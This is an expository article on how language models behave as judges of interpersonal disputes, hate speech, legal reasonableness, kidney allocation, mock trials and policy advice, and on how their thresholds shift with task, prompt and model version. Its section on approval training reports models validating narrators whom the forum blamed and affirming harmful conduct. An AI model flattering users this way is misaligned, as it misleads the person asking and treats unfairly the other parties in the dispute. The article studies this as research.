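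Catch rates can also depend on the genders of the people involved. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on posts whose narrators AITA had blamed. The models were more likely than average to catch the fault when the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and more likely to miss it when the post mentioned a husband or boyfriend. The posts may have described different kinds of conduct, which would explain some of the difference, but when Sharma and colleagues changed only the genders in the stories, their models still blamed female narrators less. Anyone using model verdicts to compare how men and women behave in relationships should therefore check the catch rate for each gender.

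### Strict and conservative models on the same disputes

The same study by Cheng and colleagues shows that real models can differ widely. They gave eight models 4,000 AITA posts and asked them to label each one YTA or NTA. The official verdict was YTA for half the posts and NTA for the other half. The table shows five of the models. Its last two columns apply each model's error rates to a more typical collection, in which people blame 20% of narrators, and to a true gap of 20 points between two groups.

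| Model | Faults caught | Innocents blamed | Blame rate in the test (people: 50%) | Blame rate if people blame 20% | What remains of a 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 5% | 27% | 14% | 8.6 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55% | 15% | 35% | 23% | 8.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 14% | 35% | 22% | 8.4 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 21% | 28% | 24% | 2.8 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82% | 47% | 65% | 54% | 7.0 points |

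GPT-4o and Gemini had similar accuracy, at 72% and 68%, but Gemini blamed more than twice as many narrators. A researcher who compared only their accuracy would miss that they give very different estimates of how often people behave badly.

In the balanced test, Claude blames 35% of narrators and people blame 50%. With the same error rates, Claude would blame 23% in the more typical collection, where people blame 20%. When most narrators are ones people don't blame, even a modest rate of false alarms can produce more mistaken verdicts of fault than the model misses. A researcher therefore can't tell from a balanced test alone whether a model will report too much or too little blame in another collection.

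Llama 3 8B would also come close to the human rate in that collection because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, even though it is the worst of the five models at telling the two kinds of post apart. This weakness would show up in a comparison between groups, where a 20-point gap would shrink to less than 3 points.

The same thing happened in practice with hate speech. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three models on tweets that humans had already labelled. Their labels marked 43% of the tweets in one set as hateful, and the model Zephyr flagged exactly the same share. But Zephyr missed nearly a third of the hateful tweets and flagged nearly a quarter of the others, and these errors cancelled out in the total. With the same error rates, it would give an estimate of about 47% for a group whose tweets were 53% hateful, and about 39% for a group whose tweets were 33% hateful.

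| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets labelled hateful | Offensive tweets missed | Other tweets labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 26.3% | 18.1% |

Zephyr was very conservative in labeling tweets offensive. Mistral and Qwen were very strict about hate speech, labeling 75% and 71% of the tweets hateful. Two teams studying the same tweets could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how hostile the platform was because they had picked different models.

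Kotte's prompt used the labels "non-hate or hate speech" without defining either, so each model had to apply its own threshold. A written definition might have made the models' labels agree more. All three are also old, small open models with about 7 billion parameters each, so their error rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

Newer models make far fewer mistakes when there is a right answer, but different models still err in different directions. In October 2026, Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten recent models the official solutions to very hard exam questions and had them judge whether 600 answers were correct (*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*). Across all versions of the prompt, accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%.

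Vaugrante and Hagendorff then looked at answers on which at least 90% of the judges, but not all, agreed. On these, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. Gemini may have been lenient partly because another Gemini model had written the answers. The accuracy figures are also less certain because the benchmark came partly from the judges' own majority verdicts.

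Average accuracy was 96.5%, so even if every mistake went the same way, the overall rate would shift by only 3.5 points. Thresholds mattered much more on the 47 answers that divided the judges most. Two judges that differed only in the underlying model disagreed on 36.5% of these. Contested disputes probably resemble these answers more than the easy ones, and they have no official solution.

Newer models still differ widely in how often they blame the narrator of an AITA post. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that the average probability of a YTA verdict ranges from 6% for GPT-4.1 to 49% for the small model Qwen3-4B.

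### Why training on approval could make a model slow to blame

One explanation for a model's reluctance to blame the narrator is sycophancy. A narrator who asks "was I wrong?" usually hopes the answer is no, and companies train chatbots partly on what users like.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far 11 models go to protect a user's "face", the image of themselves that people want others to accept. The researchers used GPT-4o to check each reply for three behaviours and compared the results with those for replies written by people. The last column covers 2,000 AITA posts in which the forum had blamed the narrator.

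| Behaviour | Models, general advice | People, general advice | Models' excess over people when the forum blamed the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation: reassures the user | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
| Indirectness: hedges instead of giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% | 57 points |
| Framing: accepts the user's assumptions | 88% | 60% | 34 points |

A reply can show all three behaviours and still blame the user, so these measures don't directly give a model's blame threshold. The *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues comes closer to measuring it, because it counted replies that affirmed what the user had done. On average, its 11 models affirmed the user's actions in 51% of the disputes where the forum had blamed the user. They also affirmed 47% of statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

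The *Science* study also tested how people react to such replies, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Across the experiments, participants rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the experiments that compared willingness to use the chatbot again, it was about 13% higher for the affirming chatbot.

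Training could turn this preference into a higher blame threshold. Developers often collect pairs of replies, ask people which they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more replies like the preferred ones. Suppose a man asks whether he was wrong to skip his brother's graduation for a football match. One reply says that he let his brother down, and the other says that he deserved a day off. If he prefers the second, training makes such replies more likely. His brother, who might have preferred the first, doesn't rate the replies.

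Existing preference data slightly favour validation. For 1,445 requests for advice, Cheng and colleagues found validation in about 38% of the preferred replies and 33% of the rejected ones. Preferred and rejected replies did not differ significantly in whether they accepted the user's assumptions, so approval may not explain why models accept them.

Neither study trained a model on user approval and then measured its verdicts. The closest evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who trained Llama 3 8B in the opposite direction, to prefer validating replies only where people had also validated the user. On posts where the forum had blamed the narrator, the model's excess validation fell from 58 points to −3. Preference data can therefore change how readily a model reassures people, so it is plausible that training on user approval makes models less ready to blame. But this can't be the full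 explanation, because Gemini 1.5 Flash also went through commercial training and blamed nearly half of the innocent narrators.

### When both sides hear that they did nothing wrong

A model that clears a narrator whom the forum blamed might be flattering the narrator, or it might have different moral standards. To distinguish these explanations, *ELEPHANT* includes 1,591 disputes told from both sides. In each, the forum had cleared the original narrator, and GPT-4o rewrote the story from the other party's point of view. A judge with consistent standards should normally blame the second narrator.

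On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama 3 8B. For example, GPT-4o cleared both narrators in a pair where a mother told her daughter that she was young, stupid and knew nothing, and the daughter later refused to help her.

Some of these results come from faulty rewriting. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a student project, found that 52% of the rewritten stories had lost important details. If a rewrite leaves out the mother's insult, clearing her may be reasonable. Counting only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 points, but it remained substantial.

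A judge that rarely blames anyone will also clear both sides, whoever is asking, so this may not all be sycophancy. For example, a judge that blamed 10% of narrators at random would clear both sides in 81% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9). If sycophancy were the main cause, retelling the story in the third person should make models much readier to blame. When Cheng and colleagues tried this, the rate of clearing both sides went from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o, from 68% to 64% for Llama 3 8B, and from 67% to 68% for Llama 3.3 70B.

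So either these models have a high threshold for blaming anyone, or their verdicts follow the slant of the account, since a story in the third person can still favour one party. A researcher who changes "I" to "he" to remove the bias will probably still get too few verdicts of fault.

### The same ranking, 24 points apart

The threshold problem also affects ratings on a scale. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines whether chatbots encourage rash decisions more when the user is upset. In one scenario, an office worker who has six months of savings and earns about $75 a month from writing wants to quit and write full time. The researchers ran 324 conversations with six commercial models and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score, from 0 to 100, how strongly the replies endorsed the plan.

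Average endorsement rose from 18.6 when the user was calm to 31.5 when the user was distressed. Two of the researchers also scored 72 of the conversations without knowing which model had replied or whether the user was distressed. Their scores were about 24 points higher than Gemini's, but the rank correlation between their average and Gemini's scores was 0.70.

The two sets of scores would lead readers to very different conclusions about how strongly chatbots endorse bad plans. If the 24-point difference held in all the conversations, the human coders' average score for endorsement of distressed users would be about 55, above the midpoint of the scale. If a study counted every score above 50 as an endorsement, a reply that Gemini scored at 35 would score about 59 with the human coders, so only their score would count as an endorsement.

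If one model scored everything higher than another by the same amount, the comparison between calm and distressed users would not change. Shin and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score everything again. Its scores were about 10 points above Gemini's, but the effect of distress was nearly the same, at 13.9 points compared with 12.9 for Gemini.

The difference wasn't the same for every chatbot, however. For replies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the effect was 19.8 points when the same model scored them and 13.2 when Claude did. The human coders' sample was designed to cover a range of replies, not to measure the effect of distress again, so the study can't show that people would have found an effect of the same size.

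### The threshold moves with the task and the prompt

A model's threshold can change from one task to another, so a researcher cannot measure it once and use it everywhere. Mistral greatly overcounted hate speech but undercounted opposition to abortion. In Kotte's sample, humans labeled 67.5% of tweets as opposing abortion, while Mistral labeled 43.9% that way because it moved many tweets into the neutral category.

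A model's leniency can also vary by task when it rates chatbots. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models scored one another's replies. On general questions, Gemini 3 Flash gave the highest scores on average, about 9.0 out of 10. On simulated mental health support, it gave an average of about 3.5 out of 5, well below the 4.3 that Llama gave, and it scored the weakest chatbot lower than any other judge did.

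The prompt also affects how lenient a model is. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test of exam answers, 81% of the judges' mistakes were lenient when the prompt was minimal, but only 52% were when it contained detailed instructions and examples. Accuracy hardly changed, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the shift.

Researchers can also move the threshold deliberately by changing the prompt. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) replaced a strict rubric for judging whether an AI agent had behaved safely with a lenient one. Between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts changed, depending on the model, and almost all the changes were from "unsafe" to "safe". A judge should become more lenient when its rubric does, but the same change of wording had more than twice as much effect on one model as on another, so a rubric that gives one model the right threshold may not do so for another.

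Making a model readier to blame doesn't necessarily make it better at telling who is at fault. Cheng and colleagues added a request for direct advice, "even if critical", to the AITA posts. Llama 3 8B then blamed 72% of the posters who were at fault, up from 35%, but also 61% of those who weren't, up from 21%. The difference between those two rates fell slightly, from 14 points to 11. That difference determines how much of a gap between groups remains in the model's verdicts. GPT-4o improved a little, blaming 59% of the posters who were at fault, up from 48%, and 10% of those who weren't, up from 5%.

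Conservatism therefore depends on the model, the task and the prompt together, so a threshold has to be measured again when any of the three changes.

### Changing models in the middle of a study

A study that runs for several years will often outlast the model it uses. Suppose a researcher tracks how often AITA narrators are at fault, and people would judge 20% of them at fault every year. Given the error rates in the AITA table, the researcher would measure 13.6% in the first year with GPT-4o and 23% in the second after switching to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The change of model alone would look like a sharp rise in bad behaviour.

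Switching models between years can also hide a real trend. If the share of narrators whom people blame fell from 40% to 20%, a researcher would measure 22.2% with GPT-4o in the first year and 23% with Claude in the second, and would miss that the rate had halved.

Moving to a newer version of the same model carries the same risk. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of versions on essay scoring and found that severity shifted in all five, without a consistent direction even within one company's models. Agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then fell by more with Sonnet 4.6. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, likewise found no reliable gain in accuracy between successive MiniMax releases.

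Using the same named version of a model may not guarantee consistent results when a company runs the model on its own servers. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested one fixed version in June and again in August. At the low-effort setting, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of the June runs and none of the August runs. One component of its bias had halved, while another was exactly the same.

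*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a more extreme case. It tested how an evaluator's preferences influence an AI agent and found a strong effect with GPT-4o in May but none in June, using the same model name and procedure. The paper attributes the change to an unannounced update. That is possible, but there were only eight runs each month, and an effect of exactly zero in every June run could also be the result of a technical fault.

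The simplest protection is to have the old and new models judge the same disputes before switching. If one blames people more often than the other, the researcher can run the new model on the disputes from earlier years, which costs little compared with collecting human verdicts again. If the old model is no longer available, the researcher can compare the new model's verdicts with the old model's saved ones.

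Another option is to use several models as judges throughout. Zhu and colleagues assign judges to cases in rotation, so that each handles an equal share and their differences from the panel's average cancel out. This costs no more than using one judge. A study of trends would have to keep the panel and the rotation the same every year. Any bias all the judges share would remain.

To catch changes that a company doesn't announce, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends setting aside a fixed, human-labeled sample at the start and rerunning the model on it after every update. In its example, a drop in kappa from 0.61 to 0.53 triggers a warning. For disputes, the researcher should also track the share of faults caught and the share of innocents cleared, because kappa doesn't measure them separately.

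## Where models side with institutions, equal treatment and the status quo

A model can have the same blame threshold as people and still favour a different side because it differs from them over what is fair. For example, two judges might each blame the landlord in half of all disputes with tenants, but one excuses landlords who enter without notice and the other excuses landlords who are slow with repairs.

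Such a leaning may be a mistake or a view that a thoughtful person could defend. Someone who wants advice from the model needs to know which, but a researcher measuring public opinion can't use the verdict in either case. If most people think a rule is fair and the model's verdict is "unfair", that verdict is an inaccurate measure of their opinion even if the rule really is unfair.

### What people and models call reasonable

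The law often requires people to act reasonably without giving a number. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked people and models to supply numbers for 25 situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs. About half of the 500 people recruited gave a "reasonable" amount, which the researchers compared with the models' answers, and the rest gave an "ideal" amount. The 26 models came from six companies, and each answered every question 20 times.

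The researchers conclude that the models broadly track human judgment but show signs of leaning towards government and corporations. The table shows most of the questions they base this on. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen model answer is higher than a randomly chosen human one, counting ties as half.

| Question | People's median | Models' median | Chance that the model's answer is higher |
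|---|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 | 94% |
| Weeks a defendant waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 | 79% |
| Minutes a police traffic stop should take | 12 | 15 | 66% |
| Months a former employee can be barred from working for competitors | 6 | 12 | 78% |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% | 17% |
| Likelihood that a company found liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% | 29% |

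Patel and colleagues write that no model average or median was "wildly divergent" from the human one, which is hard to reconcile with a ninefold difference on detention. Their removal of extreme answers can't explain that difference either. They kept 219 of about 247 people on this question, and even if the other 28 had all given longer periods than every model, the 94% would fall only to about 83%.

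The models' answer may still be defensible, because the prompt asked for a "legally reasonable" amount and US immigration law normally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final removal order. Some models may have reproduced that figure, though half of their answers differed from it by at least 60 days. A lawyer might prefer 90 days to the public's 10, but a researcher who wanted to know how long ordinary people think the government should be able to detain someone would get an answer nine times as high as theirs.

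The evidence for a general lean towards corporations is weaker. Models allowed a builder smaller cost overruns than people did on a $10,000 contract, and they tolerated fewer data breaches at a technology company. They also set a lower price for a city demonstration permit, which favours the protesters over the government. Patel and colleagues say they didn't design the questions to detect such leanings, and they call the findings preliminary.

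The evidence that models vary less than people is stronger. The spread of answers differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models' answers were closer together. Almost every model answer on the landlord's notice was 24 hours, and at least half of the model answers on the demonstration permit were exactly $50. On detention, though, model answers were much more spread out than human ones. Earlier studies found a narrow range of ratings from individual models, but these answers came from 26 models combined, so even a large panel of models may give a single answer to a question on which people differ.

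### Responsible, but not to be penalised

Models also differ from people on whether someone's bad choices should count against them. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested this with stories in which two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of harmful behaviour, while Patient B's drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet may have contributed to the illness. The researchers gave the stories to 12 models, seven of them tested both with and without extended reasoning, for 19 configurations in total. The human answers came from an earlier study with the same questions.

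People and models held Patient B about equally responsible for the behaviour, with average ratings of 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. In a related set of stories, they chose whether to give the kidney to A, give it to B or decide at random. Patient A was chosen by 67.6% of people, but in only 9.4% of answers from models with reasoning and 24.7% from models without it. Most model configurations decided at random nearly every time. When asked whether it would be unfair to decide based on B's behaviour, models averaged 5.6 out of 7 and people 3.9.

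A model's agreement with people on one question can be weak evidence that it will agree with them on the next. A researcher who compared only the ratings of responsibility would have found a gap of 0.01 points and might reasonably have trusted the model's answer on how to allocate the kidney. That researcher would then have reported that the public wants a lottery, when two thirds of the human participants wanted the kidney to go to Patient A.

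Models still preferred chance when the option read "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance", so the wording doesn't seem to explain the choice. Hosseini and colleagues also examined the reasoning models wrote before answering. In most answers that rated Patient B highly responsible but still chose at random, the reasoning acknowledged the responsibility but set it aside for fairness or equal treatment. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer, but here it is consistent with the high unfairness ratings.

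A few configurations behaved differently but still didn't match people. Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to Patient A almost every time and never chose at random. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern, but it chose Patient B in about 20% of its answers, compared with 3.2% for people.

The models' answers do not show what the human participants thought, whether or not those answers are ethically defensible or typical of people elsewhere. Equal treatment regardless of past conduct is a respectable position in medical ethics, and Hosseini and colleagues point out that there is no consensus for penalising patients for their behaviour. They also note that the human samples were mainly Western and educated, so people elsewhere might be closer to the models, or further away.

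The difference also affects experiments. When the researchers varied whether Patient B had known about the health risks, people's answers hardly changed. But among models without reasoning, the share of answers giving the kidney to Patient A fell from 37.4% when B knew the risks to 12.6% when B had no easy way of finding out. This shift is also defensible, since informed choice matters in medical ethics. But an experimenter who used these models in place of people would report that a patient's ignorance has a large effect on public support, when the human answers show almost none.

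The models' preference for deciding at random varied with the medical setting. When the patients needed a hip replacement, and smoking complicated recovery but hadn't caused the disease, models chose Patient A in 23% of answers, compared with 16% for kidneys and 12% for lung cancer treatment. Most of the increase came from a few models. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 always decided at random for kidneys and lung cancer, but chose Patient A 85% of the time for hips. Human benchmarks for kidneys would therefore have been a poor basis for correcting its verdicts on hips.

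### An earlier kidney study with the opposite result

An earlier kidney study by the same researchers and John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai seems to contradict this one. Fetzer (2026) describes it in *Who gets the kidney?* for Penn State University. The team presented the study in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Models chose which of two patients should get a kidney, based on traits such as age, number of dependents, health and drinking habits. The researchers varied one trait in some comparisons and several in others, and sometimes let the models flip a coin instead. They compared the results with choices that hundreds of people had made in earlier studies.

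People often declined to choose, but models almost never did, even when a coin flip was an option. Models also tended to focus on one trait, such as drinking, while people weighed several. Drinking could therefore decide a model's choice in this study, but in the later one it did not for most models.

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to the stories. In the later study, the patients differed only in a behaviour that did not affect their medical outlook, and the models declined to act on it. In the earlier study, a model might have taken heavy drinking as a sign that the transplant would do less well. That would reconcile the results, though the models tested may also have changed between the studies.

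Being decisive isn't necessarily an error, because someone has to receive the kidney. But unwillingness to choose is also an opinion, and researchers might want to record it. Suppose 40% of people prefer the younger of two patients, 25% prefer the older and 35% would flip a coin. A model that always chooses the younger would match the most common answer, but its answers wouldn't show that most people didn't choose that patient.

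### Jurors who suspect more and convict less

Models can also fail to act on their own judgment in a criminal trial. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) repeated a mock-jury experiment that Fraser and co-authors ran with people in 2023. Each juror read an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial. The transcript had 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race (Black or White) and job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five), and how long the alleged assault took to come to light (5, 20 or 35 years). GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every version 32 times, for 2,304 trials in total.

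On average, the models put the probability of guilt at about 64%, compared with 59% for people. Yet they returned a guilty verdict in only 21% of trials, compared with 49% for people. The models had to answer nine extra questions, on topics such as the accuser's credibility, before giving a verdict. These questions probably don't explain the gap, since two of the models returned guilty verdicts in only 26% of trials in a pilot without them.

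If jurors convict whenever their estimate of guilt passes a fixed threshold, and their estimates roughly follow a bell curve, the figures imply a threshold of roughly 60% for people and a little over 70% for the models. The models' caution is easy to defend, because criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt and a 64% chance of guilt falls well short of that. But a researcher using models to predict jury verdicts would expect fewer than half as many convictions as the human jurors returned.

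Claude was more cautious than the other two models. Its estimates of guilt barely varied, and the regression results imply that it almost never convicted. For the overall conviction rate to be 21%, the other two must have convicted in roughly 30% of their trials.

The table compares what moved the verdicts. The odds ratios come from all three models together.

| Case fact | Effect on people | Effect on models' odds of convicting |
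|---|---|---|
| Five accusers instead of one | More guilty verdicts | 18 times higher |
| White defendant instead of Black | More guilty verdicts | 1.58 times higher |
| Dentist instead of landscaper | No robust effect | 1.25 times higher |
| Report after 5 years instead of 35 | No robust effect | 1.60 times higher |

The models treated White defendants more harshly, as the human jurors did. A defendant's race should make no difference to the verdict, but models used to study how people judge should reproduce this bias. The models also gave higher estimates of guilt when less time had passed, partly because they rated the accuser's memory as stronger. That is a sensible way to weigh evidence, but a researcher using these models to study mock jurors would report an effect that the original experiment didn't reliably find.

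The effect of social status is less clear. It was at most four percentage points, which may have been too small for the human experiment to detect. When o1 compared transcripts side by side, it rated the landscaper more likely to be guilty every time, even though the models had convicted the dentist slightly more often in separate trials.

### Policies already in place

Chatbots also support existing policies much more often than new ones, according to *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, a paper by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović in *Environmental Research Communications*. The University of Waterloo publicised the finding in October 2026.

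ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes the experiment. The researchers wrote 24 basic policy dilemmas by combining four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three roles for the user and two phrasings. They raised the cost of each plan from 1% to 100%, one percentage point at a time, and described the plan at each step both as new and as already in place. They gave the resulting 4,800 prompts to six chatbots. Another model sorted the 28,800 replies into "proceed", "backtrack" or "unclear", and one researcher checked a sample by hand.

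In one dilemma, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. A chatbot advised against introducing the pause. When the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it. Across all the dilemmas, the chatbots backed existing plans about 70% of the time and new ones about 34%.

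Those percentages give an odds ratio of about 4.5, while the researchers report 7.5. The higher figure probably comes from comparing replies to the same dilemma, which removes differences between dilemmas. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, so switching chatbots or pooling their answers would probably leave most of the bias in place. In the same paper, the researchers also found no strong sign of the bias in recommendations for recipes or home heating.

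Some of the gap could come from a tendency to say no. In the turbine example, "no" both rejects the new pause and keeps the existing one. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found this tendency when models answered moral dilemmas, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. Unless the two phrasings in the Waterloo study cancel out the tendency, its 36-point gap combines a preference for existing policies with a preference for "no".

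People have a status quo bias too. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large, nationally representative sample rated a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving, and gave it lower ratings when it was planned than when the identical layout was already in place. A model standing in for people should therefore show about as much of this bias as they do. Cheung and colleagues compared models with people and found that the models were more likely to endorse doing nothing, even when acting might have helped more people.

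Suppose 60% of people would support a policy already in place and 50% would support it if it were newly proposed. A researcher using the chatbots' averages would report a gap of 36 points instead of 10, and would wrongly conclude that most people oppose the proposal. A better test would give people and models the same dilemmas, including a neutral version in which neither option is in place, as *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) does. Comparing answers with the neutral version would show whether a model's support rises for existing policies, falls for new ones, or both.

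Caution about change can be reasonable, because an existing policy has usually survived some scrutiny and repealing it has drawbacks. In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes suggests that favouring the status quo might be good for proven medical advice, but he considers it harmful on climate because the status quo produces high emissions. The chatbots even recommended electric cars less often than people in the user's country were already buying them. One possible reason is the age of the training text. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) describes the concern that models trained mainly on historical data reproduce established views.

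Private disputes often have a status quo too. If one sister wants to stop hosting Christmas and another wants the family to carry on as usual, a model that favors the status quo might side with the second sister whatever the merits. The Waterloo experiment covered policy, so it doesn't show how often this happens in family quarrels. A researcher could find out by swapping which sister wants the change.

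### No single political direction

These leanings are not all on one side of politics. Longer detention of immigrants and longer limits on former employees suggest a lean to the right, while refusing to penalise a heavy drinker for his illness suggests the left. Reluctance to convict favours the defendant, but longer waits for trial favour the state. A preference for existing policies could protect a carbon tax in one country and a coal subsidy in another.

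Patel and colleagues note that their results conflict with earlier findings that chatbots give liberal answers. They suggest that the models may have responded differently because the questions were less obviously political than ones about a party or a famous controversy. They also didn't ask about participants' politics, and if the sample leaned liberal, the models would look further to the right by comparison.

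A model's leaning can be hard to interpret even on a single subject. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* reports that earlier chatbots stressed the government's responsibility for climate change and played down the role of businesses and investors. That could reflect a preference for public action or a tendency to avoid blaming companies.

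A researcher therefore can't remove these leanings with one political adjustment. Shifting every answer rightward to offset a supposed liberal bias might bring the kidney verdicts closer to people's, but it would probably push the models' detention period further above the human median of 10 days.

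## Whether the verdict survives a change of wording or prompt

A model's leaning is worth measuring only if it stays the same when someone asks the question another way. Suppose a model blames a man for missing his sister's recital, but clears him when the instructions come after the story instead of before it. The man's conduct is the same in both prompts, so the layout must have changed the verdict. A researcher who tried only one layout would not discover this.

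To measure how often this happens, van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite their 2,939 AITA posts from early 2025 in 11 ways, each meant to leave the conflict intact. Three were surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the time of day, or added an irrelevant one such as the weather. Two changed the viewpoint. One of these retold the post in the first person without any trace of the forum, and the other retold it in the third person, about "the main person". The other six inserted a sentence meant to sway the judge, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two people checked 100 rewrites, and both found the core conflict intact in every one.

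The four models then judged every version. A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the model's most common verdict across three readings of the original post. The first column of figures shows how often those three readings did not all produce the same verdict.

| Model | Inconsistent on the original | Flipped by surface edits | Flipped by a change of viewpoint | Flipped by a swaying sentence |
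|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Surface edits to the posts flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which on average is within the models' own inconsistency on the original posts. GPT-4.1 was an exception, with a flip rate nearly double its inconsistency. Even so, adding an irrelevant sentence about the weather rarely has much effect on the verdict.

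Changing the viewpoint flipped 24.3% of verdicts, far more than inconsistency can explain. However, the models judged these versions with different labels, such as "Main_At_Fault" instead of YTA, so the figure combines the effects of the retelling and the labels. In one first-person version, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" First-person versions flipped 21.3% of verdicts, and third-person versions flipped 27.3%. Researchers who remove forum slang so that a model won't recognise a post may therefore change the verdict.

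The effect on a study depends on what it estimates. About 55% of the verdicts that flipped when the viewpoint changed switched between blaming and not blaming the narrator. The rest only moved between labels such as "nobody at fault" and "the other party at fault". Under the usual two-way coding, which records only whether the narrator is to blame, about 13% of all verdicts changed. Of these, 1,852 moved towards blaming the narrator and 1,254 towards clearing them, so the overall rate of blame rose by less than 3 percentage points. A researcher estimating that rate would get a similar result from either viewpoint, but one studying which kinds of conduct attract blame would be working with different verdicts in many cases.

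### The caffeinated tea

Across all the rewrites, the models changed 54% of their "nobody at fault" verdicts and 51% of their "everyone at fault" verdicts, but only 9% of verdicts blaming the other party alone. In one of the fragile cases, the narrator's girlfriend, who often has severe anxiety after drinking caffeine, asks for a cup of Earl Grey. The narrator asks whether she is sure and tries to change her mind, and she feels judged. The narrator ends the post by asking whether it was wrong to question her decision.

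Three of the four models found nobody at fault. When Gemini replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", all three switched to blaming the narrator alone. If the models were simply sycophantic, the new sentence should have helped the narrator.

Unlike a change of viewpoint, this edit adds information about the narrator's attitude, and people might also dislike the defensiveness. But the models' explanations criticised conduct already in the original post. Claude called the narrator "paternalistic", and DeepSeek objected to the attempt to influence the girlfriend's decision. Across all the posts, adding this kind of self-justification raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone by 1.9 percentage points.

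### Changing only the prompt

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the instructions while keeping the posts the same. Their standard prompt asked for a label and then a paragraph of explanation. On 100 original posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message in which developers tell a model how to behave, changed 22.5%.

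Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's, although GPT-4.1 had been the most consistent model when the prompt stayed the same. Repeating one prompt is therefore a poor test of whether a verdict will hold under a different one. The system prompt also used shorter definitions of the labels, so moving the instructions may not explain the whole effect.

These rates would probably be lower in an ordinary collection of posts. For the prompt tests, van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled 1,200 original and rewritten posts, divided equally among four verdicts that GPT-4.1 had given. Half the sample therefore had the easily changed verdicts "nobody at fault" or "everyone at fault", which together make up about 9% of the forum's official verdicts.

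The largest change came from removing the instructions altogether. When the models received only the post, they usually responded with sympathy and practical advice, and verdicts blaming the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The sample was balanced by verdict, so neither figure is the rate to expect across ordinary posts, but the fall shows that much of the blame depended on asking for a judgment.

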